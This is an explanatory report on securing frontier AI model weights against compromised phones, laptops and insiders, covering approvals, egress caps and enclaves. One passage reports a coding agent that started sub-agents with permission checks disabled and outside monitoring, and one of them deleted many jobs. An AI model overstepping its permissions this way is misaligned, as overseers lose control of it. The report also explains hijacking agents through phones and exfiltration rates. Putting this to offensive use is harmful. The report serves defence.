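A hardware key cannot check whether the computer it is plugged into has been compromised. Most keys have no screen, so the researcher has to rely on her laptop to see what she is approving. If an attacker controls the laptop, he can show her an ordinary login prompt while he sends the key a different request. When she enters her PIN and touches the key, he gets a valid signature. He also records the PIN, so next time he needs only a touch. Requiring a touch for every signature prevents him from logging in unnoticed all night, but he can still use the touches she makes several times a day.

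He may not even need to do that. Once she has logged in, the key isn't used again until the next login, which under AAL3 can be up to 12 hours later. Anyone who steals the laptop's session token before then may be able to use her account from another computer, even if she has unplugged the key and taken it home.

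## Separating work devices from personal phones

Hardware keys let employees log in without their phones, but people also use phones for work in other ways. A researcher may read work email on her phone, share its clipboard with her laptop, or use it to assign tasks to a coding agent. An attacker who controls the phone can exploit all of these uses.

### Four ways to handle phones at work

In the loosest arrangement, the employee installs the company's chat and email apps on her own phone, and the company controls her accounts but not the device. An implant on the phone gets everything the apps can show, along with their session tokens. The company can end those sessions once it learns of the implant, but it can do little before then.

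A managed work area separates work apps from the rest of a personal phone. On Android, this is called a work profile, and iPhones have something similar in managed apps and accounts. The employer can stop staff from copying text from work apps into private ones, and can erase the work area without deleting family photos. This helps protect against careless copying and ordinary malicious apps on the private side.

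A separate work area on a personal phone offers little protection against an implant, because the operating system enforces the separation and the attacker controls the operating system. The operators of Triangulation had root privileges and copied other apps' databases. Marking some of those apps as an employer's would not have stopped them. A work area can have its own passcode and keep its data encrypted until the employee enters it, but she does that every day, so the attacker can wait until the data is decrypted.

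The employer can't rely on device management software to detect a compromised phone, because a compromised operating system can send it false information. Some phones can also produce an attestation of the software they started with. But an implant like TriangleDB runs only in memory, on a phone that started normally, so the attestation would be accurate even though the phone was compromised.

A stricter option is a separate work phone, which the company buys, limits to a few apps and updates promptly. The employee's personal phone then holds no work messages or sessions for an implant to steal. The work phone is also harder to target, since some zero-click attacks start from a phone number and fewer strangers will have this one. The number is still in colleagues' contact lists, though, and an attacker who does get into the work phone can reach all the work data on it. Employees also tend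 to carry both phones together, so the personal one can still record a meeting.

The strictest arrangement allows no phone access to sensitive work. The company's servers refuse connections from every phone, including company-owned ones. An on-call engineer can still get a phone alert that something needs attention, but she has to open her laptop to find out what. Spyware on the phone then has no work data to read, but it can still record conversations through the microphone, which only rules about which rooms phones are allowed in can prevent.

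A laboratory can use different arrangements for different systems. Systems that can lead to the weights need the strictest one, because in the other three an implant on the phone gets whatever access the phone has. For ordinary email and chat, a work phone is a reasonable compromise if the laboratory accepts that attackers will sometimes read the messages.

### RAND's rules for devices

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer the most detailed public list of device rules for AI laboratories. They wrote it to protect research methods and expect laboratories to add these rules to their existing weight protections.

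At level 2, every phone, laptop and tablet that connects to systems holding research secrets must be centrally managed. Central management enforces encryption, screen locks and updates, and allows remote wiping. A personal phone with a managed work area would apparently qualify.

Level 3 bars personal devices from AI research, even if they could connect through a VPN. The company must also restrict mobile email, either by banning it on phones or, particularly on iPhones, by replacing the built-in mail app with an approved one that follows company policy. Replacing the app removes a familiar target, but it doesn't protect the mail from an implant that already has root privileges. Other rules limit copying and screen capture, require unused ports to be disabled, and call for periodic inspections of the most sensitive devices. Inspectors may take a machine apart to look for hidden radios or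 keyloggers.

At level 4, any phone used for research must run in a hardened mode, such as Apple's Lockdown Mode. Staff can do little research on these phones, because level 4 also bars them from sharing sensitive methods through mobile messaging. They can get remote access only from approved fixed locations, which rules out hotel rooms.

These device rules alone would not make access to the weights independent of phones, because a company-managed phone can comply with them at levels 3 and 4 and still approve a login.

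### Links between the phone and the laptop

Even if a laboratory bans phones from its systems, its laptops may still exchange data with phones all day. Phone and computer makers build these links for convenience, and many are on by default.

| Link | What a compromised phone gains | What cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud account | Documents, notes and photos that the laptop uploads | Block personal Apple, Google and Microsoft accounts on work laptops |
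| Synced passwords | Passwords and passkeys saved in the laptop's browser | Turn off browser sync and password saving; keep the work password manager off phones |
| Shared clipboard | Text copied on the laptop, and a way to change what the user pastes there | Turn off Handoff on Macs and clipboard sync on Windows |
| Mirrored messages and notifications | Previews of work chat and email | Turn off phone mirroring and companion apps; send no work notifications to phones |
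| Cable | A chance to pose as a keyboard or network adapter | Charge phones from the wall; let laptops accept only approved USB devices |
| Hotspot | A position between the laptop and the internet | Forbid phone hotspots; give travellers a separate mobile modem |
| Nearby unlocking | Help in opening a laptop that someone has stolen | Turn off unlocking by phone or watch |

The shared cloud account causes the most trouble because several of the other links depend on it. It can also hold more than files. A Mac, for example, can store its disk encryption recovery key with the owner's Apple account, so an attacker on the phone may be able to unlock a laptop that an accomplice has stolen. The employer should hold that key instead. No account should be signed in on both a phone and a computer that can reach the weights, a rule that covers most of these cases.

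If a work laptop shares its clipboard with a personal phone, an implant on the phone can read the access keys and commands that researchers often copy on their laptops. The implant can also replace the text on the clipboard. A researcher who copies a command from a colleague's message and pastes it without looking may then run the attacker's command instead.

Using a compromised phone as a laptop's hotspot poses a limited risk. The phone carries the laptop's traffic, so an implant can see which servers the laptop contacts, block connections or redirect them to fake pages. It can't read properly encrypted traffic, and a hardware key won't sign for a fake page. The remaining danger is an attack on the laptop's networking software. A laptop that sends everything through the employer's VPN and ignores other devices on the local network exposes much less of that software. It should do this on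 hotel Wi-Fi too, since the router may be no more trustworthy than the phone.

Staff need a USB port for their hardware keys, so the laboratory cannot block all USB devices. Management software can allow approved key models and block everything else. The laboratory should test this with a real phone, since a phone can connect to a laptop as several kinds of device.

### A workstation used only for the weights

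A work laptop with no links to a personal phone is still used to open email attachments and web pages from strangers. If that laptop can also read the weights, one malicious attachment could give an attacker access to them. A laboratory can avoid this by giving the few people who work directly with weights a second computer used only for that work. This computer has no email, chat or general web browsing, runs only approved software, and connects only to the cluster.

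Letting researchers open a clean virtual machine from their everyday laptops may save money, but it gives little protection. The laptop displays the virtual machine's screen and sends it every keystroke, so an attacker on the laptop can see and control both. It is safer for a researcher to sit at the protected workstation and open email in a remote session on a less trusted machine, provided that the session can't pass files or clipboard text back to the workstation.

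The cluster also has to recognise the workstation. When the IT team sets it up, the workstation's security chip creates a private key that can't leave the chip, and the laboratory issues a device certificate for it. When the workstation connects, the cluster's gateway asks it to prove that it holds the key, and refuses any computer that can't. For this kind of access, the formula from the invented laboratory becomes

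Access = hardware key AND PIN AND certified workstation.

A phone can't supply the third item, even if an attacker gets the first two. But many companies automatically issue a device certificate to any device on which an employee signs in to the management system. If that system accepts phones, an attacker may be able to get a certificate for a phone. The laboratory should therefore issue these certificates only to computers in its inventory, and a staff member should approve each one from another certified workstation.

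### Sessions that work on only one device

Attackers collect session tokens because most tokens work on any computer. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Sekoia attributed, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers compromised or cloned websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria. Visitors with out-of-date phones lost data without tapping anything. On iPhones, the attackers took browser cookies or full device data and left nothing installed. Sekoia thinks they may have used the cookies to enter webmail accounts through sessions that were already open.

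A service can prevent this by tying each session to one device:

1. When the researcher logs in, her computer's security chip creates a key pair for the session, and the service stores the public key.
2. The service gives her browser a token that expires soon, say after ten minutes.
3. When the token expires, the service sends a random challenge. The chip signs it, and the service issues a new token.

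An attacker who copies the token to his own computer can use it for at most ten minutes, because he can't sign the next challenge. An ordinary token could work for up to 12 hours under the government's AAL3 rules. Google developed a version of this protection for Chrome, called Device Bound Session Credentials, but it works only with websites that support it.

A laboratory that already uses device certificates can eliminate even the ten minutes during which a copied token would work. The service records a hash of the workstation's certificate with the token. On every connection, the workstation must prove that it holds the matching private key, so a copied token fails immediately on any other computer.

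Tying access tokens to a workstation works only if every service checks that the token is being used from that workstation. A login service may tie its own token to the workstation but then issue code storage or command-line tools ordinary tokens that work from any computer. These tools often save the tokens in plain files. The security team can find such tokens by copying every token from a test workstation to another computer and seeing which still work.

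Device-bound sessions don't help against an attacker who controls the device itself, whether it is a phone or the workstation.

### Coding agents that take instructions from a phone

Several companies sell coding agents that a user can direct from a phone. Users can give tasks to OpenAI's Codex agent through the ChatGPT app and start Claude Code sessions through Anthropic's Claude app. In these cases the agent usually works on a copy of the user's code, on a temporary computer in the cloud. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced Remote Control, which lets users control a Claude Code session on their own computer from a phone. The computer fetches its instructions over an outgoing connection, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop Remote Control from working.

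A phone that can send instructions to an agent effectively has the agent's access. Suppose a researcher logs in at her workstation in the morning with her hardware key and starts an agent that can run jobs on the cluster. At lunch she checks on it from her phone. An attacker who has compromised the phone can type an instruction into the same session, and the agent will carry it out with her permissions. The attacker doesn't need the hardware key, because she already used it to log in. The workstation's certificate is also valid, because the agent is running on the workstation.

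Many agents ask for permission before they run a risky command. If the request appears on a compromised phone, the attacker can approve it, just as they could approve a login prompt. They can also read whatever the agent displays, which may include unpublished research code.

Removing the agent's phone app may not be enough. Some agents also take tasks from work chat or from comments on a code-hosting site, and both have phone apps. If a laboratory disables the agent's app but still lets staff assign it work in chat, an attacker who controls an employee's phone could assign it work through the chat app.

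Even an agent with no access to the weights can put them at risk. An attacker could tell the agent to make a small change to a training script. If a researcher later runs that script on the cluster, the attacker's code runs with her access. Someone should review an agent's changes at a certified workstation before the code can run on any system with access to the weights.

If an agent can reach the weights, the server should accept instructions and approvals for it only from certified workstations, whichever app the user types them into. A phone can safely show that a job has finished, and it can have a stop button, since an attacker who presses it only causes a nuisance. The agent should also have its own permissions, narrower than its user's.

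RAND's rules for research secrets only partly address the risk of staff controlling AI agents from their phones. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues forbid developers who work with sensitive methods to use cloud coding assistants that send data to outside vendors. An AI laboratory often runs its own agents on its own servers, so it could follow that rule and still let staff control them from phones. The researchers also warn that an internal assistant with broad access may show people information they have no permission to see. An attacker could use a compromised phone to get the same information from the assistant.

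### Are phones now secure enough to trust?

The evidence that phones have become very hard to attack is better than it was a few years ago, so someone might object that much of this is unnecessary.

Apple's Lockdown Mode closes many of the ways into an iPhone. It blocks most types of message attachment, some web technologies, and FaceTime calls from anyone the owner hasn't called in the past 30 days, according to BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*. It also turns off 2G and 3G. In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in this mode, as MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) reports. Amnesty International's security lab had seen no such case either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026). Amnesty's statement is stronger evidence than Apple's because its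 researchers examine victims' phones and it doesn't sell iPhones, but neither organization can count attacks that left no trace.

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement works at a lower level, in the chip. Many exploits make a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Apple's system is based on memory tagging, in which the chip attaches a small tag to each piece of memory and to each pointer, the value a program uses to find that piece. If the two tags don't match, the chip stops the program. A tag has four bits, so an attacker who guesses at random is right about one time in 16, and a wrong guess usually crashes the target program.

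Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* presents the system as a defence against mercenary spyware, which it says was behind the only system-level iPhone attacks Apple had observed in real use. That is out of date, since Google later traced the Coruna kit to ordinary criminals. Calif, a California security company that has itself broken the protection, says Apple's research suggests that the new chips disrupt Coruna and DarkSword.

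Hobbyists are also struggling to jailbreak iPhones. A jailbreak exploits a phone's flaws, much as spyware does, to remove its restrictions. The first public jailbreak for iOS 26 took 326 days to appear, and MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reports that on iOS 26 it covers only two early versions, on phones with the older A12 and A13 chips. However, public jailbreaks only show what people release for free, and someone with a working exploit for the newest iPhone can sell it or keep it secret.

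On 25 April 2026, a researcher on Calif's small team found two flaws in macOS. By 1 May, the team had an exploit that gave an ordinary user root access on a Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement switched on. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and write the exploit, though Calif says that getting past the new protection also took human expertise. The attacker already had to be running a program on the Mac, so a remote attack would need more than this exploit. Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*.

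In October the company demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1 at a conference in Paris. There was no sign that anyone had used the flaws it exploited in real attacks. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that the jailbreak survived a restart, the first on a current iPhone to do so since iOS 9. Restarting a phone erased TriangleDB, but staff shouldn't count on a restart to clean every phone.

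On 3 November, Calif posted a video of a jailbreak on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, with the comment "Lockdown Mode helps, until it doesn't." The attack began with a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's system for passing files between nearby devices. Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video* says the phone stayed compromised after an update to iOS 27.2.

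The video is weak evidence that a spy could do the same remotely. BGR notes that the user had to accept the file, so this was not a zero-click attack. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* says that Calif had published no technical details by 8 November, and repeats a warning that such videos are easy to fake. Calif has a good record, having reported 38 flaws to Apple between March and the summer, so the demonstration is probably genuine, but it does not show that Lockdown Mode fails against the attacks it was mainly built to stop.

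Android has similar defences. Android 16 introduced Advanced Protection, a single setting that blocks apps from unknown sources, turns off 2G and uses memory tagging on phones whose chips support it. Memory tagging would not stop spyware like ResidentBat, which relies on permissions rather than a software flaw. Sekoia's findings include an Android attack from 2026, but it worked only on old versions of Chrome and an unpatched Qualcomm driver, so it doesn't show how well Advanced Protection works. It shows why updates matter, and on Android these arrive at different times depending on the manufacturer and carrier.

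Attackers still target phones. Apple sent spyware warnings to users in 110 countries in the summer of 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), and to users in 99 countries that autumn. Smalley's *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (2026) reports that one journalist in the autumn round had received his third warning of the year. Germany's federal cybersecurity office told recipients to assume that their phones might be compromised, according to BusinessToday.

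Suppose hardening makes each phone ten times safer. The illustrative risk of 0.5% a year falls to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one compromise among 400 phones is

1 − 0.9995^400 ≈ 18%

in one year, or about 63% over five. That is far better than the original 87% a year, and it makes hardened modes well worth requiring on work phones. But it also assumes that every employee keeps the mode on and installs every update, which a laboratory can't enforce on phones it doesn't own. And an attacker with a new exploit that works against hardened phones could use it on all 400.

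## Limiting what any stolen login can do

Hardware keys and certified workstations make it hard for an attacker to log in as a researcher, but if he takes over her workstation, he can wait for her to log in and then use her session. A laboratory can limit what he can do from there by setting up its servers so that one login, even a genuine one, is never enough to take the weights.

### Weights that stay on the servers

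If a researcher can download a model to her laptop, so can anyone who logs in as her. The laboratory should therefore keep weights only on its servers and let staff use a model without reading the file. For someone who studies how a model answers questions, this works as follows:

1. She sends a prompt to a gateway, which checks that her account may use that model.
2. The gateway passes the prompt to an inference server, a machine that runs the model.
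3. The inference server reads the weights from storage under its own machine identity and computes the answer.
4. The gateway sends her the text of the answer.

Her account has no permission to read the storage, so an attacker who logs in as her can't read it either. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can work the same way. She submits examples, and the server trains the model and keeps the new weights.

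A case at Anthropic shows the benefit of limiting what a stolen login can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic says they took no weights. But the company learned of the problem only through an outside tip in April 2026, which left plenty of time for someone to use the model without stealing it.

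An attacker can also train his own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. According to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make another model clearly better at high-risk tasks. If each transcript were 20 kilobytes, 10,000 of them would total 200 megabytes, one ten-thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model. A limit designed to stop the theft of weights would not catch so little data, so a laboratory has to limit distillation by capping how much each account can ask.

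Some researchers need more than a model's answers because they study the numbers inside it or write the code that trains it. Their programs have to run where the weights are. A program that can read the weights can normally copy them too, so these few people need the controls described below.

### Permissions that expire

Suppose such a researcher has to read the weights directly for four hours, twice a month. If her permission is permanent, an attacker who gets into her account at any time can read them too. If it expires after four hours, she holds it for 8 of the month's 720 hours, or about 1% of the time. A thief with a session token that works for ten minutes would probably miss those hours. An attacker who controls her workstation can wait for her next request, so expiry does little to stop him.

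The four-hour permission should cover one model and one task, and any job that depends on it should stop when it ends. Otherwise an attacker can start a program before then and leave it running.

The same limits should apply to coding agents, and the servers should enforce them. The Risk Report summarised by ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover those agents, so the company found out through the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. An attacker with that employee's login could presumably have given the same agents worse instructions.

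### Two-person approval

With two-person approval, a researcher can't grant herself the permission. A sound version has five steps:

1. She opens a request on her certified workstation. It names the model, the program that will run, where the results will go, how long she needs and why.
2. The server fixes the text of the request, so that nobody can change it later, and picks an approver from a list.
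3. The approver reads the request on his own certified workstation, which fetches it directly from the server.
4. If he agrees, he enters his PIN and touches his hardware key. The challenge that the key signs includes a hash of the request, so nobody can reuse his signature for a different one.
5. The server checks that two different people have signed on two different workstations. It then grants the permission and cancels it when the time is up.

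The server should pick the approver, because an attacker who can choose will pick someone careless or someone whose devices he already controls. If the server picks at random, an attacker who controls one of 12 approvers can keep submitting requests until that approver is picked, so the server should also count refused and abandoned requests.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires two people to approve important operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. At least one of them must belong to a small group of weight custodians, who pass the strictest vetting in the standard. It also repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty, so that two people have less opportunity to collude. The standard is still a first draft, version 0.1, from a task force that Thiergart helps to lead.

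Thiergart and colleagues allow two ways to enforce the rule. One is a software workflow like the five steps above, which an attacker can bypass if he takes over the server that runs it. The other is split knowledge. The laboratory encrypts the weights with a key K, chooses a random number A of the same length, and computes

B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One custodian holds A and another holds B. Either share alone reveals nothing about K, but together they give it back, since A ⊕ B = K. An attacker who takes over the approval server still lacks both shares. The machine that combines them does hold K while the work lasts, so it needs as much protection as the weights.

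Whichever method a laboratory uses, changing the list of approvers must also require two people. If one administrator can add a name alone, an attacker with that administrator's login can add a second identity he controls and use it to approve his own request.

### When both people approve on phones

Many companies send approval requests to phones because people answer them quickly there. Suppose a laboratory has 12 approvers, any two of whom can release the weights by tapping "approve" in an app. If each phone has a probability p of compromise, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker holds at least two is

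1 − (1 − p)^12 − 12p(1 − p)^11.

The second term is the chance that he holds none, and the third is the chance that he holds exactly one. With the illustrative yearly risk of 0.5%, the result is

1 − 0.9416 − 0.0568 ≈ 0.0016,

or about 0.16%. A manager who saw only that figure might reasonably be satisfied.

But 12 names make a short list, and a state that wants the weights can work through it. Suppose it has an exploit that succeeds against each phone 30% of the time. The same formula gives

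1 − 0.0138 − 0.0712 ≈ 0.915,

or about 91.5%. The rule is the same and so are the people, but the attacker now almost always gets his two approvals. Requiring a third phone would only bring the figure down to about 75%.

The design is even weaker if the researcher makes her request with a hardware key and only the second person uses a phone. An attacker who has taken over her workstation can make the request himself and then needs only one of the 12 phones.

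| Chance of compromise per phone | At least one of 12 | At least two of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, with no campaign | 5.8% | 0.16% |
| 10%, in a campaign | 72% | 34% |
| 30%, in a campaign | 98.6% | 91.5% |

All three probabilities are illustrative, but the independent figure is so much lower than the others that a laboratory shouldn't rely on it.

Approvals therefore need separate hardware and a screen that the phone doesn't control. A hardware key used with a phone would provide only the first, because an implant on the phone could swap the request, just as an attacker on a compromised laptop can. A phone can safely notify an approver that a request is waiting, as long as he has to read and answer it at his workstation.

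An attacker who controls both the researcher's workstation and her phone can still try to persuade the approver, by opening a request in her name and messaging him that it's urgent. The approver should check with her in person or through somebody who is with her, as the security team would after a spyware warning. He should also refuse requests he doesn't understand, which is much easier to demand of an approver who sees two a week than of one who sees 50.

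The two-person rule also doesn't protect against an attacker who controls two workstations. He can submit the request on one and show the second person a false screen on the other. A limit on how fast data can leave would still slow him down.

### How long the weights take to leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights in a given period. It applies to every user, including an attacker who has every login and approval he needs.

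Take again the model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), which fills two terabytes. A fast connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so copying the model takes

2 × 10^12 / (1.25 × 10^9) = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. A thief could finish before anyone had read the first alert. At one megabyte per second the same copy takes two million seconds, or about 23 days.

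A thief can shrink the file by rounding each weight to four bits, a quarter of the original size. The model will usually still work, though somewhat less well. Lossless compression saves less space. The thief may also settle for a smaller model, such as one with 70 billion parameters.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 23 days |
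| The same model at four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 5.8 days |
| 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 140 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 39 hours |
| The smaller model at four bits each | 35 gigabytes | 28 seconds | 10 hours |

An attacker can also use several connections at once. If the systems holding the weights have 20 outgoing connections, each capped at one megabyte per second, he can copy out the full model in 28 hours and the four-bit version in seven. Capping each data centre separately creates the same problem if several hold copies, because he can take a different part from each. The laboratory therefore has to cap the combined rate across all connections and data centres, and base that cap on the smallest model it must protect, in its most compressed usable form.

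A laboratory that limits transfer speed also needs to limit total volume. At one megabyte per second, a thief could take 2.6 terabytes in 30 days, enough to copy the whole model every month if nobody noticed. If the laboratory also required two-person approval to send out more than 50 gigabytes a month, a thief without that approval would need ten months to take the four-bit version, but could still take the small model within one month.

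The cap should apply to data leaving the systems that hold the weights. If it covers only the company's internet connection, the thief can copy the weights at full speed to a less protected machine inside the company, then look for another way to get them out, such as a pocket-sized drive, which can hold two terabytes.

Hardware limits on outgoing data work only if the protected models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state. Suppose a public chat service produces ten million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at about four bytes each, or 40 megabytes of text per second. A cap that lets this through would also let a two-terabyte model through in 14 hours, if the thief could disguise the weights as answers. A laboratory with this much output relative to the size of its models needs other controls.

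### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues deal with the problem partly by keeping the public out. They design for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research, and for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They argue that such a laboratory will get more and more of a model's value from using it internally, so their network has no connection to the internet and no part that customers can reach. A company that also sells access to the same model would have to run a copy elsewhere, with weaker protection.

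This network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that hold the weights and everything that must read them directly. Each enclave occupies a single facility. An attacker can't use a stolen login from outside because there is no route in. They would have to reach a terminal inside one of the facilities, which are guarded and don't allow phones.

Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap in hardware so that it holds even when monitoring misses the theft. A software setting would be weaker, because an attacker with an administrator's login could raise it. They suggest several ways to keep the necessary traffic small:

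- moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave
- removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers
- sending out totals instead of individual results
- letting the protected model write plans for experiments, which less capable models outside then carry out

The draft lists the right figure for the cap among its open questions. The figure depends on the size of the model and on the attacker.

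Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted disks. No network may link two enclaves directly, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about a form of training in which the sites exchange updates by disk once a day. They also ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough.

Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Otherwise, an attacker in a researcher's session could write a short program to package the weights for theft. Researchers can still experiment freely in the wider network, where programs can't read the weights directly.

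Signing each program doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker might combine several approved operations to get data out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current AI chips can't prevent it. They see promise in chips that accept operations only in an approved order, and in merging operations into larger blocks that somebody has checked as a whole. They also want chips that block the host computer from reading their memory, so that an attacker who controls the host can't copy the weights. Some commercial chips offer part of this, but designing such features into a chip takes years.

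### What laboratories report

Almost all public information about laboratories' own controls comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic has published the most. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists six ways attackers could get in, starting with attacks on employees' devices, including phones. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic doesn't specify what device the second person uses, although the calculation for 12 approvers shows that much depends on it.

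Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary. It expected them to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed, which implies that in May 2025 they weren't yet that low. Anthropic reported that setting the limits had also helped by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

Anthropic said it designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns. It excluded states that target the company specifically, as well as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. It therefore did not claim to stop an attacker who uses a zero-click exploit against a researcher with such access.

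Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, provides for regular risk reports. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls on weights, including egress limits, two-party approval, hardware keys, device authorisation and a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, and the public version doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell whether two-party approval, for example, has exceptions. ai.rud.is also reports that sophisticated insiders and states with new exploits remained out of scope, and that Anthropic believed no frontier developer could yet stop them.

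In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under air-gapped conditions, with no connection to outside networks, mostly to measure how much the isolation would slow people down. It hadn't focused on the physical security to match, but it planned to run some inference systems in isolation in the near future. It had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic intends the check to detect tampering, but it could also make it harder to smuggle weights out disguised as answers.

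In a 2024 post on securing its research infrastructure, OpenAI described requiring more than one person to approve access to storage that holds sensitive weights, and using network rules that let research systems send data only to approved destinations. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels on the RAND scale for models with particular dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can learn more from it about the company's targets than about the controls it runs. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind for contributing to the SL5 draft, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. Neither company has said publicly that it will adopt the draft.

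## Running phone-free rooms

The simplest way to keep a compromised phone from recording a meeting is to leave all phones outside the room. A cap on outgoing data can keep two terabytes of weights inside a data centre, but it can't stop spyware on any phone in the room from recording a researcher as she explains an unpublished training method.

### What a phone-free room protects

Keeping phones out of a room stops an implant from recording what people say there and from photographing their screens and whiteboards. It also stops a phone from connecting to the machines in the room by radio or through a charging cable.

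Switching the phone off isn't enough, because an implant can make a phone look switched off while it keeps recording. Flight mode and signal-blocking pouches may stop the implant from transmitting during the meeting, but it can save the audio and send it afterwards.

A phone-free room doesn't protect anything that people discuss elsewhere. A team may keep talking in the lift after leaving, and somebody may post a summary in work chat. The room also has no effect on remote login. If a researcher can reach the weights from her laptop at home as well as from a workstation in the room, an attacker can target the laptop instead.

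A laboratory can make access independent of phones without phone-free rooms. A phone beside a workstation might pick up a PIN from the sound of typing, but the attacker would still lack the hardware key. The rooms are mainly useful for protecting secrets short enough to overhear or photograph, and machines that hold the weights.

### Government rules for SCIFs

The US government publishes detailed rules for SCIFs, the rooms where it handles its most sensitive intelligence. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) sorts portable devices into three levels of risk:

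- Low-risk devices can't record or transmit. Calculators and receive-only pagers are examples.
- Medium-risk devices can record or transmit, but somebody can physically disable those features. They include tablets and mobile phones that only make voice calls.
- High-risk devices need more complex safeguards, and for some of them no adequate safeguard exists. They include smartphones, cameras and anything that transmits by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

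Within the United States, the official who accredits a SCIF may admit low-risk devices as they are. Other devices first need safeguards that reduce their risk to low. The official may approve high-risk devices for official business if the government or a contractor owns them, so there is no obvious way to get an employee's own smartphone approved. A device that someone has taken abroad and left unattended is permanently barred from SCIFs. A laboratory could sensibly apply this rule to laptops left unattended in hotel rooms.

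The same document requires an ordinary SCIF wall to have a sound transmission class of at least 45, which means that people outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. That rating corresponds to a reduction of roughly 45 decibels, so about 1/30,000 of the sound's power gets through. Rooms with amplified speech or video calls need a rating of 50, which lets through roughly 1/100,000. If the walls don't meet the standard, the operators can place noise generators beside doors, windows and vents.

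These ratings describe what a person would hear with unaided ears. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says they are not meant to stop deliberate interception with equipment. A phone left against the outside of the wall might therefore capture more than a passer-by would hear.

The rules on radio signals have become stricter since 2020. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) reports that a 2025 update requires radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild. The update also adds TEMPEST measures, which stop equipment from leaking information through stray signals, sound or vibration. Sources disagree on the deadline. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Security Industry Association, 2026) gives the end of 2028 for all SCIFs in the United States, while *Leasing SCIF Space* says defence contractors have four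 to five years, depending on the agency.

### Sandia's graded areas

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, grades its sites by how sensitive the work is instead of banning phones everywhere, as its *Mobile Devices* and *Who and What Can Go Where?* (2023) explain.

| Area | Phone managed by Sandia | Employee's own phone | Visitor's phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less restricted parts of the site | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
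| Hallways and break rooms in a "limited area" | Allowed | Allowed | Barred, with a few exceptions |
| Offices in a limited area | Allowed, except during classified conversations | Barred | Barred, with a few exceptions |
| "Secure Space", vault-type rooms and SCIFs | Barred | Barred | Barred |

Staff must turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth before they bring a phone into a limited area. They may leave it unattended only at storage points with blue signs, and may not carry it through an area where phones are barred to reach one. If somebody misuses a personal phone, Sandia National Laboratories may confiscate it, ask for the passcode and wipe or destroy the phone without compensation.

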